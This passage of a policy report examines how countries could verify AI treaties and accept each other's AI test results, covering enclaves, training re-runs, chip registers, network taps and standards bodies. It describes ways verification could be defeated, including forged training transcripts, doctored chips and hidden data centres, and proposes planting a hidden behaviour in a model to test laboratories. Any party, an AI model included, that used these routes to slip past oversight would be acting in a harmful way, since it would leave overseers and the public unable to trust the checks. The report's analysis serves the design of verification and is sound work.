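| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

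The enclave itself roughly doubled the price. Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors, and using those in place of a graphics chip multiplied the price by about 22. Together that makes about 48 times. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the enclave.)

If the 3,000 attempts in the biological testing clause needed 500 tokens each, the prototype would take more than nine days and cost about $87, while the graphics chip would finish in about two hours. That cost would not prevent a treaty, but the size of the model is a more serious obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress even this small model to fit it into the enclave, which probably explains much of the lower score. In a test for dangerous knowledge, an artificially low score would favour the developer, because the compressed copy might fail where the full model would succeed.

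Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with enclaves could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. When they wrote, an enclave couldn't span more than one chip, and frontier models need several. Harack (2026) is more optimistic, reporting in *AI Verification* that the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have shown that mutually private testing works and could use it at scale today. Brundage and colleagues were more cautious because such trials had been small.

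Even Harack would trust today's enclaves only with commercial secrets. If the United States or China tried hard to break one, Harack writes, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them". Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign a false result, and researchers have already found attacks on several commercial designs. China would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is probably American. The two countries could repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers, and each could rely on the result from the manufacturer it trusted more. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then leak the model.

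### Proof by mathematics alone

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. The developer turns the model's calculation into a long series of equations and produces a proof that some set of weights matching the published fingerprint gives the stated answer. China can check the proof on its own computers without learning the weights.

Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That is right in principle, but according to Schnabl and colleagues such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. If proving an answer took 1,000 times as long as producing it, a ten-second answer would take almost three hours to prove. The developer would normally have to see the questions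 too, because its own computers produce the proof.

For now, these proofs suit small calculations. For example, a developer could use one to show that a published score follows from a fingerprinted set of graded answers. Enclaves are much closer to handling a whole test.

### Re-running pieces of the training

Some rules would limit how a developer trains a model, and testing the finished model can't establish whether the developer followed them. Most work on this problem starts from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In the paper's design, software built into each chip at random moments saves a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory, and stores a fingerprint of that copy where inspectors can later find it. The developer keeps a transcript of the whole training run, including the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints of the full model.

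Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask for the transcript that explains each fingerprint. To see whether a transcript is genuine, they pick random segments and train those again, on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust. They start from the recorded weights at step i, use the recorded data for the next k steps, and accept the segment if

‖W′ᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

where W is the recorded result, W′ is the inspectors' result and ε is a small allowance. They need the allowance because the same training on the same data can give slightly different numbers each time.

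Suppose 1% of the segments are false and inspectors check 300 segments. The chance that they find at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, by the same calculation as for an agent's 300 clean trials. This chance hardly depends on the total number of segments. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations is divided into 100,000 equal segments, the inspectors repeat only 0.3% of the work. This would take about nine days on a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of the speed that Shavit assumes.

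The 95% holds only under these assumptions:

- The developer can't predict which segments the inspectors will choose, and can't alter its transcript afterwards.
- A false segment always fails the check. If it fails only half the time, the chance of catching the developer drops to 78%.
- At least 1% of the segments are false. If only one in 10,000 is, the chance is about 3%.
- The transcript covers all the training. If the developer leaves a whole run out, checking segments will never reveal it.

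Forgery is the hardest of these problems. Researchers have produced false transcripts that pass the original version of this check, and a government might be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training itself cost. Shavit suggests making the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. But in reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its training data during training, so the developer can't commit to it in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this gap is larger than it was in 2023.

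*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a later design that re-runs recorded blocks of work inside enclaves. The fingerprints must match exactly, but the recalculated numbers only need to agree within a tolerance. The design covers a model's answers as well as its training, and checkers can divide the blocks among many enclaves to save time. The two sides would not need to build a shared cluster, but they would again have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

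### Accounting for the chips

To check whether a developer has left work out of its declaration, inspectors can compare the declared work with the work its chips could have done. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for only 6.8 million, the missing 400,000 are enough for about 6 × 10²³ operations at the speed used above. At that rate, a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than 17 months, but ten data centres with gaps of this size could together finish it in less than two. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such distributed training may force inspectors to monitor even fairly small sites.

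This accounting depends on knowing how many chips there are. Shavit proposes a register that records each chip's serial number and owner from the factory onwards. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips, so a register is more practical than it sounds. Scher and Thiergart also think tracking chips is more reliable than hunting for secret buildings. Inspectors could start by visiting known data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that they stay there.

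Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit estimated that, with 10 million chips worldwide, about 232,000 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 checks each, this would take 232 inspectors. A run 100 times as large would leave traces on 100 times as many chips, so about 2,300 checks would be enough. The number of checks needed rises as countries buy more and faster chips.

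A nearby server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply might mean that someone has moved the chip, or only that the network is busy. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study of ways to enforce American export controls, therefore recommends combining these messages with physical inspections. It finds that the system is affordable but has significant shortcomings. Scher and Thiergart warn that a smuggler could extract the chip's secret key and have another device answer in its place.

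### Watching the cables, the power and the staff

A verifier could check the data entering and leaving a data centre instead of checking its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside. The device sends the verifier a fingerprint of each message, while the developer keeps the message. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer has to produce the matching messages in a secure facility. Computers there can repeat the declared work to check whether it gives the same output.

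Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. A developer could try to smuggle data out in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers, so the device evens out the timing and rewrites those parts. The developer worries that the device might send China more than fingerprints, so a passive splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the developer a copy of everything China receives.

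The device makes it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building through the cables. It doesn't prevent the work itself, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out the door. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

The electricity that chips use can also help show what they are doing, because training a model and answering customers produce different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the current that graphics chips draw can be used to check an operator's claims about their work. Scher and Thiergart expect such checks to be difficult if a government disguises its work, for instance by running extra calculations to change the pattern.

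Satellites can photograph construction and cooling equipment, and energy records can show unusual demand. A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but one with 5,000 needs perhaps 7 megawatts and could pass for a factory. Neither source shows what the chips are computing.

Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can expose a secret data centre as well as a false record. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one person reports it within a year is 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 know. This assumes that they decide independently, but a government that threatens their families could silence all of them. For that reason, Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these methods unclear, even though they are the easiest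 to start.

### What is ready

Estimates of how long the rest would take depend on how determined a cheat the method must withstand. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey, judges that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computation in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
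|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Available now | Governments can intimidate staff |
| Counting chips at known sites | Available now, if inspectors can enter | Misses unknown sites |
| Satellites, energy data and intelligence | In use now | Can't reliably show what chips calculate |
| Tests in existing enclaves | Usable for some commercial models | A powerful state might break them |
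| Devices outside the chip, such as network taps | Perhaps months to build and install, according to Harack and colleagues | Few tests so far against skilled attackers |
| A neutral data centre for re-running work | Needs years of research and construction | Both sides must trust the building and everything in it |
| New security features inside chips | Several years to design, make and install | Hard to prove that the chip has no hidden functions |

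The estimate of months for outside devices seems too optimistic for a treaty between great powers. A team might build a working device in that time, but persuading each side's intelligence service that the other side can't defeat it would take much longer. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both chip-based methods and outside devices until substantial research has been done.

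Some of that research has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The article also says that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its results, including the failures. Publishing the failures is especially useful because a rival has little reason to trust a report that lists only successes.

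But these are racks, and a frontier data centre may hold more than 100,000 chips. In July 2026, staff from leading AI companies signed a statement saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors come from both countries and elsewhere, still found that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. It would be unwise to assume that the five years of serious effort began in 2025.

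### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The usual model for verification between states that distrust each other is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods to see which could apply to AI.

Nuclear inspectors mainly count material. At each site they work out

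missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

and investigate if the result is larger than measurement errors can explain. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because turning it into a weapon could take only weeks. A violation is detectable in time if the inspectors' schedule is shorter than the cheat's.

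Accounting for chip-hours uses the same calculation. If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁵ operations, 5,000 H100 chips could exceed the limit in about 58 days, so monthly inspections might catch the run halfway through. With 50,000 chips, it could take six days, and monthly inspectors would usually arrive too late. They would need continuous records and an alarm that went off at, say, a tenth of the limit.

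The comparison with nuclear material no longer holds once the model exists. Counting the stock can reveal a theft of plutonium but not the copying of a model, because the original stays where it was. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail and can be sent over a fast connection in under 15 minutes. The copy can then run on unmonitored hardware. Inspectors therefore have to act before training ends or keep the weights from leaving the building.

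The amount of computation that is dangerous also falls over time, because better algorithms keep reducing how much a given ability requires, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. The chips that can train a dangerous model also run hospital software and homework tools, while plutonium has few ordinary uses.

For the United States and China, old missile treaties may be a better guide than the IAEA, whose inspections mostly cover countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked vehicles leaving it that were large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The network devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose would also check what crosses a site's boundary, and each side could demand the same access it gave.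 The inspectors at Votkinsk had an easier task, though, because missiles are much harder to smuggle out than data, which can be carried on a pocket-sized drive.

### Hidden data centres

The most damaging objection to a treaty of this kind is that a government could sign it, open its known data centres to inspectors and train its most dangerous model somewhere else. CSET calls it indisputable that smugglers are diverting AI chips to China and other countries, and nobody knows how many. A register that started tomorrow would therefore miss some American chips, and it would also miss some Chinese ones if China chose not to declare them.

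Secret projects are hard to sustain. They need chips, power and engineers for months, and any of these may give them away. If every new chip goes into the register, the older unregistered ones will matter less as they age. Harack and colleagues think intelligence agencies can help check whether a country's declarations are complete, even if the agencies can't see every calculation.

Governments could also set limits that a hidden stock of chips couldn't easily break. Suppose they suspect that 50,000 H100 chips are missing. Those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in six days but would need about 19 months for 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁷ operations would therefore be much easier to verify than one of 10²⁵, but it would miss many capable models. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Countries can currently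 hope to verify limits on the very largest training runs, but those limits would not cover a lot of dangerous work.

### Doctored chips and spying inspectors

Even at a declared site, a chip might contain a hidden change, ordered by its manufacturer's government, that makes it sign false attestations. An advanced chip has billions of parts, and inspectors can't check its whole structure without destroying it.

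Simpler devices are a partial solution. A network tap doesn't need the most advanced chips, so two countries could make its parts together in an older factory, or inspect a simple design closely. One country could also build 100 identical devices and let the other choose 50 to take apart. If ten of the 100 were doctored, the chance that all ten avoided being chosen would be less than one in a thousand. Using several unrelated methods also helps, because a cheat has to defeat all of them at once. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests exercises in which experts try to cheat the whole system.

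Inspection could also be a cover for espionage. An inspector who walks through a data centre may learn how a company arranges its chips, and may see military equipment if the government keeps any there. Shavit suggests removing the storage from selected servers and taking the chips to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the building. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which costs little if they plan for it before construction.

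The neutral data centre is the hardest place to protect, because it would receive the weights and training data of both countries' best models. Its designers would have to assume that both countries' intelligence services were trying to break in. Until someone builds one that can withstand this, the United States and China could practise verification on an open-weight model, whose weights are already public. Experts from each country could try to forge the other's training records.

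## Getting one country's results accepted in another

Most countries will never inspect a foreign data centre, so they will have to decide whether to rely on tests run elsewhere. Suppose an institute in London checks the biological weapon claim and concludes that the evidence supports it. Kenya can accept the report, ignore it or ask to repeat the work. If every country repeats the work, developers will face dozens of nearly identical tests, and the few people qualified to run them will duplicate one another's work. Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test or audit results, avoids this. Countries have used it for ordinary goods for decades.

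### How a lifejacket report crosses a border

Suppose a laboratory in Hong Kong tests a lifejacket that its maker wants to sell in the United States. American officials can rely on the report if four things are in place:

1. A written standard describes the test, such as how well the jacket must keep a person's face out of the water.
2. An accreditation body has confirmed that the laboratory can run that test properly. It uses ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, which covers staff skills, equipment, methods, records, impartiality and the uncertainty of results.
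3. Accreditation bodies in other countries have checked the one in Hong Kong.
4. The American government has decided to accept reports of this kind.

ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation, used to handle the third step. Its members, rather than ILAC itself, accredited laboratories, and they evaluated one another. ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* reports that by October 2025 its agreement had 121 signatories from 122 economies, and that they had accredited more than 114,600 laboratories. A successor, Global ACI (2026), took over in January 2026 and now runs a single agreement for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. Partners of HKAS, Hong Kong's accreditation body, treat the reports it endorses as technically equal to their own under this agreement, according to HKAS's *FAQ / Information*.

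The ILAC agreement is between accreditation bodies, so it doesn't oblige any government to let a product in. Each regulator decides that separately. The US Coast Guard, for example, chose to accept tests of lifesaving equipment from laboratories accredited under it, according to ASTM, an American standards organisation.

Laboratories also take blind tests. An organiser sends the same sample to all of them, perhaps water with a known amount of lead, and scores each result as

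z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score beyond 3 in either direction is a fail. Singapore's first score for Llama 3.1 on school maths, 89.9%, would have failed such a check. With a reference value of 96% and a spread of 1.5 points (both chosen for illustration), z would be about −4, and Singapore would have known to look for the fault in its program.

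A harder version would suit frontier testing. The organiser could secretly train an open-weight model to have a harmless but well-hidden behaviour, then see which laboratories found it. A laboratory that missed it shouldn't be deciding whether models pass tests for biological misuse risk.

### What exists for frontier AI

Global ACI could oversee the accreditation of AI laboratories without any new international body. The other three links are mostly missing.

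Accreditation bodies have begun to work on AI, but on different questions. Britain's UKAS has accredited BSI, a certification company, to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Anthropic obtained a certificate to this standard in January 2025. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing risk, but not whether a model helps people make weapons.

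ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American accreditation body ANAB accredited an Nvidia laboratory that inspects robots and other physical systems. The next day a Polish institute announced that its "ICT/AI" testing facility had been accredited to ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation covers only named tests, and NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) states that the facility's are security tests for internet-connected consumer devices, so a government that read only the facility's name could easily mistake it for an accredited AI tester.

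No government appears to have promised to accept another's frontier AI test results as its own. Doing so would be hard now, because accrediting a laboratory requires a written test method and no one has written one for these tests.

### Who writes the standards

Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC. Each country has one member, and members decide by consensus. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, had published 18 and were developing 35.

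European standards can have legal force. If the European Commission finds that a standard matches the AI Act, it lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it are then legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. National bodies such as NIST write their own guidance and bring it to the international committees. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also writes standards, but on AI testing it has mainly brought people together. Participants in a 2025 workshop complained of confusing terminology and unequal access to models, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. One group asked for a continuing dialogue on security tests for frontier models.

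| Subject | Document | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | ISO/IEC 22989 | Published in 2022 |
| Testing in general | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published in November 2025 |
| Verification and validation | ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Final draft in 2026 |
| Attacking a system to find its weaknesses | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Registered as a project in April 2025 |
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 | Published in 2023, as guidance |
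| Risk management for the AI Act | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Quality management for the AI Act | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026 |
| Bodies that audit AI management | ISO/IEC 42006 | Published in 2025 |
| Schemes for assessing AI systems | ISO/IEC 42007 | In development |
| Data in incident reports | ISO/IEC 25870 | In development |

The standards in the table are less useful for frontier AI than they appear. The EU requested the European standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and deals with frontier models through its Code of Practice instead. The ISO (2025) testing specification adapts older software-testing standards to AI and helps testers choose methods according to risk. The ISO/IEC project on attacking systems is the closest to the biological testing clause, but it will offer general guidance for any technology.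 A laboratory in Nairobi could follow all of it and still not know how many attempts to make or what counts as a success.

### Three years for one standard

ISO usually takes about three years to bring a standard from proposal to publication, and EN 18286 took about as long. The European Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023, and the draft went out for comment in October 2025. Members finished voting in June 2026, according to CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), and the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. OpenAI's best model was GPT-4 when the Commission made its request, and the company had built and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by the time the standard took effect.

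Test methods become outdated even faster. A committee that started writing SWE-bench Verified into a standard on the day it appeared would still have been drafting when OpenAI abandoned the test 18 months later.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to work faster. In October 2025 they gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, and agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier round of comments went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from that round would then wait for the next version. EN 18286 had its final vote and was still published about six months before the date given in its catalogue entry at the comment stage, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. But most of the other standards were still drafts in July 2026, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came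 into force and postponed the duties they support.

Speed also makes it harder for outsiders to follow the work. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Publishing an interim specification is a better way to save time than cutting out votes. It needs less agreement than a full standard, and the committee revisits it after a few years. The ISO documents on testing are of this type. An interim specification saves months, but it is still too slow for a test that lasts 18 months.

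Another option is a living annex, which a named group can change within weeks while the main text stays fixed. This is fast enough, but it gives the group a lot of power, because the choice of tasks largely determines which models pass. The group would need to publish each change with its reasons and give other countries time to object, except when a test had leaked.

Legislators can also set a goal and leave the methods to others, as the AI Act does. The goal then lasts for years, but companies have nothing definite to follow until the methods are ready, which is why the EU had to postpone the Act's duties.

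Combining the last two would work best for a frontier baseline. The biological testing clause already puts its tasks and attempts in annexes, so governments could agree on the clause once and let testing institutes update the annexes. When a test changes, laboratories should run the old and new versions side by side for one round, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a lower score meant a safer model or a harder test.

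### Costa Rica's short list

Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister, proposed a less ambitious start in Geneva, which she called "minimal viable interoperability". In the United Nations transcript, she lists five things to advance before the 2027 Dialogue while countries work towards recognising one another's tests, audits and certificates.

| Step | What exists in December 2026 | Progress |
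|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | An ISO vocabulary, though laws use words such as "transparency" differently | Good on paper, weak in law |
| Comparable risk classes | Overlapping lists of dangers, with different definitions and thresholds | Little |
| Consistent documents | The Hiroshima reporting framework, and Japan's comparison of it with ASEAN's | Some, all voluntary |
| Compatible incident reports | The OECD's form, and an ISO standard in development | A form, but no duty to share it |
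| Testing in many languages | Joint exercises in up to ten languages | Tried, but with unreliable automated grading |
| Mutual recognition | Accreditation agreements for other products | Not started for frontier tests |

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) judges the first five achievable by 2027, because they are technical and "not overtly political". That seems right for terms and incident forms, which are mostly drafted already, but it is too hopeful about risk classes. The United Arab Emirates' adviser told delegates in Geneva that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". The EU classifies systems largely by how people use them, the United States has voluntary rules that vary by sector, and other countries require companies to register algorithms or label content. Risk classes determine which companies have duties, so governments will argue about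 them. As with the baseline, they could start with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Mutual recognition has the least support. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, the co-chairs reported four areas of convergence, and mutual recognition was not among them.

### Trying it on a small scale

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product on a small scale while a regulator watches. Amandeep Singh Gill proposed linking sandboxes in different countries so that regulators could run joint pilots and share the evidence. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also want such pilots and point to the Global Financial Innovation Network, through which financial regulators let firms test products in several countries at once.

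Costa Rica and Latvia could each let one hospital use the same AI agent to book appointments for three months. Both hospitals would keep logs in the same format, and each regulator would then try to judge the system using only the other country's logs. If the Latvian regulator couldn't tell what had gone wrong at the Costa Rican hospital, the two countries would know which parts of the log format to fix.

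That would be an inexpensive way to test shared documents and incident reports. It wouldn't help much with the weapon claim, because no regulator would invite would-be attackers into a sandbox, and a trial with a few hundred users would miss most rare failures. Gill et al. are in effect describing a way to test applications, but a frontier baseline also needs tests of the underlying model.

Camelli and de Mooij, at New York University, have the most complete plan for getting one country's results accepted in another. Under their roadmap, the UN's scientific panel and national regulators would jointly develop a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, including the point at which developers must disclose. A separate annex would supply templates for mutual recognition agreements. The UN would help countries work out which of their rules are equivalent, while ISO, the IEC and the ITU would handle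 the technical standards.

The plan allowed 24 months: six to agree on the outline, twelve to develop the content and six to negotiate a text for the General Assembly. Nearly a year later, the co-chairs' points of convergence don't include the outline. The plan also calls for the Panel to define test protocols and recommend benchmarks, but the Panel doesn't make recommendations. The Network of government institutes would be a more natural author, since its members have run joint tests, but most countries don't belong to it. The General Assembly gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular budget, so governments would have to fund the work voluntarily.

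The templates are the most useful part, because two countries could sign one without waiting for the rest. For example, Kenya might agree to accept British tests of biological misuse for one year if Kenyan staff can read the logs and Britain reports any later fault within three days.

### How aviation does it

Civil aviation, which Leonardo Cervera Navas cited as a model in Geneva, has relied on mutual recognition for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and adopting a new one takes about two years. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a country must recognise another's certificates for aircraft and pilots if they were issued under rules at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A country that can't meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own practice differs.

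ICAO doesn't inspect airlines. Since 1999 it has audited governments, asking several hundred questions about their laws, inspectors, licensing and accident investigations. A state's score is

satisfactory answers / questions that apply to it × 100

and in recent years the world average has been roughly 70%. After more than 25 years of audits, then, the average state still falls short on about three questions in ten.

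Thailand shows what happens to a state that does badly in an ICAO audit. Auditors found serious weaknesses in how it certified airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. In June 2015 ICAO put a red flag against Thailand on its public website. The United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December, which barred Thai airlines from starting new American services. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but the United States didn't restore the rating until April 2025. ICAO had no power to ground aircraft. It published its findings, and other governments imposed the restrictions.

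Much of this could work for AI. An international team could audit a country's testing institute instead of every model, and publish the score. Other countries would accept the institute's reports by default, and stop if it failed an audit. Accreditation bodies already do something close to this with one another, so the auditors wouldn't have to invent the method.

The sanction is harder to apply to AI. A country can turn away an aircraft or block an online service, but it can't recall model weights that people have downloaded. Bargaining power is also uneven. Bogantes Zamora told delegates that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. If Costa Rica refused an American model, its own users would lose more than the developer. A large market such as the EU, or a group of smaller countries acting together, would have more bargaining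 power.

Aviation regulators also have two advantages that AI regulators lack. They have a century of crashes to learn from, and they usually publish what investigators find. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so a two-year wait for a new standard is tolerable.

Aviation also shows the risk of accepting another country's certification. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and other countries largely relied on their decision. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. European regulators then insisted on their own review and cleared the aircraft to fly again about two months after the Americans did.

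When 20 countries accept one report, they all share its mistakes. If only one laboratory tests a model and it has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, there is a 10% chance that all 20 countries will miss it. With a second laboratory that has the same error rate, the chance that both miss it falls to 1%, provided their mistakes are independent, which they won't be if both use the same prompts. Countries in a recognition agreement should therefore ask for reports from two laboratories, in different countries and with different test teams, which still costs far less than 20 tests.

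### What countries without an institute need

Pakistan's delegate stated the problem in Geneva: "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess." According to Camelli and de Mooij, more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub. Most of them need enough skill to read a foreign report critically and notice what is missing, but they don't need a national institute that can do everything.

Countries could share the cost of assessments. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, assessing each of six developers four times a year would cost about $7 million to $14 million, excluding laboratory trials. Twenty-four countries could each pay for one assessment and receive the results of all 24. This would work only if developers gave a shared laboratory the same access they give METR or the British institute. The African Union or ASEAN could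 request that access with more authority than any one of their members.

Some of the work has to be done locally. Only people who speak Kiswahili well can tell whether an automated judge is grading Kiswahili answers properly. Checking 200 answers at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, or one person's working week.

Training can start on open-weight models without a developer's permission. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B fits on one server with eight H100 chips, which costs about $4,000 a week to rent at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Trainees could repeat one of the Network's published exercises and compare their results task by task, then spend a few months working at an established institute. The documents cost less, although 159 Swiss francs is a high price for ISO's 34-page testing specification, which should be read worldwide.

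Countries also need to be present when others write the tests. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a trust fund like the one that pays for scientists from poorer countries to take part in the UN's climate panel. The fund needn't be large. Bringing two experts to New York from each of the 118 countries left out of the other main discussions would cost about $1.2 million, assuming $5,000 a trip.

Money wouldn't solve every case. Geetha Raju of the Centre for Responsible AI in India was due to speak in Geneva about incident reporting but could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read her statement. The next Dialogue is in May, so invitations should go out early enough for people to apply for American visas.

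## Who would adopt a common baseline

Earlier invitations would bring more delegates to New York, but the United States and China, the two governments that matter most to a frontier baseline, can already attend whenever they like. According to Paula Bogantes Zamora, American and Chinese institutions produced 88% of the notable AI models of 2025. If neither government accepted the baseline, it would not cover most of the systems it was written for, unless other countries found a way to make the developers follow it.

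### The United States

American officials object less to testing than to anyone outside the United States being in charge of it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States also voted against the Panel's members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay the only other country opposed.

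In early November, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). Both statements are compatible with a voluntary scheme like the White House Accord, in which American companies hire their own auditors, but neither is compatible with a compulsory assessor that answers to a UN body.

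Taken literally, the condition about China allows a guardrail that doesn't put American developers behind, either because it hardly burdens them or because Chinese developers are under the same one. In the second case, Washington would want proof that the Chinese developers were complying. So an administration that dislikes global governance still has a reason to want verification, at least of China.

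The United States does sign non-binding statements. After the New Delhi summit in February 2026, it joined China and dozens of other countries in signing a statement that called for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* notes that the statement contains no binding commitments.

### China

China's official position sounds much closer to Guterres's. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI and proposes testing systems according to their level of risk. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

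China is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. So far 29 countries have signed up, which is a respectable number for a new body but less than a sixth of the UN's membership. Poorer countries have a clear reason to join, because China presents the organisation as a way to share technology and skills as well as rules.

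American critics see a contest over who writes the standards. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, say China's diplomats are on an "AI governance" offensive. They may be right about the motive, but a government can support a sensible rule for selfish reasons. A better test of China's position is whether it would let foreigners check a Chinese developer. The 2023 initiative heavily emphasizes national sovereignty and contains nothing on inspections, so supporting an institution in principle has required very little of Beijing so far.

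### The European Union and the countries that mostly buy AI

The EU is the only large party that already enforces something like a frontier baseline, and its warning about a race to the bottom suggests that it wants others to come up to its level. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also signed the September call described below. European companies would gain if their competitors elsewhere had to do the same paperwork.

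That ambition is close to what worries Pakistan, whose delegate objected in Geneva to standards that a few countries write and then export to everyone else. Pakistan wants a part in writing the rules. Brazil instead defended its regulatory autonomy, meaning its freedom to depart from them. It could keep that freedom under a baseline, because a minimum duty on frontier developers would not stop Brazil from adding duties of its own. The duty would also place little burden on Brazil, since nearly all the companies doing the tests would be foreign.

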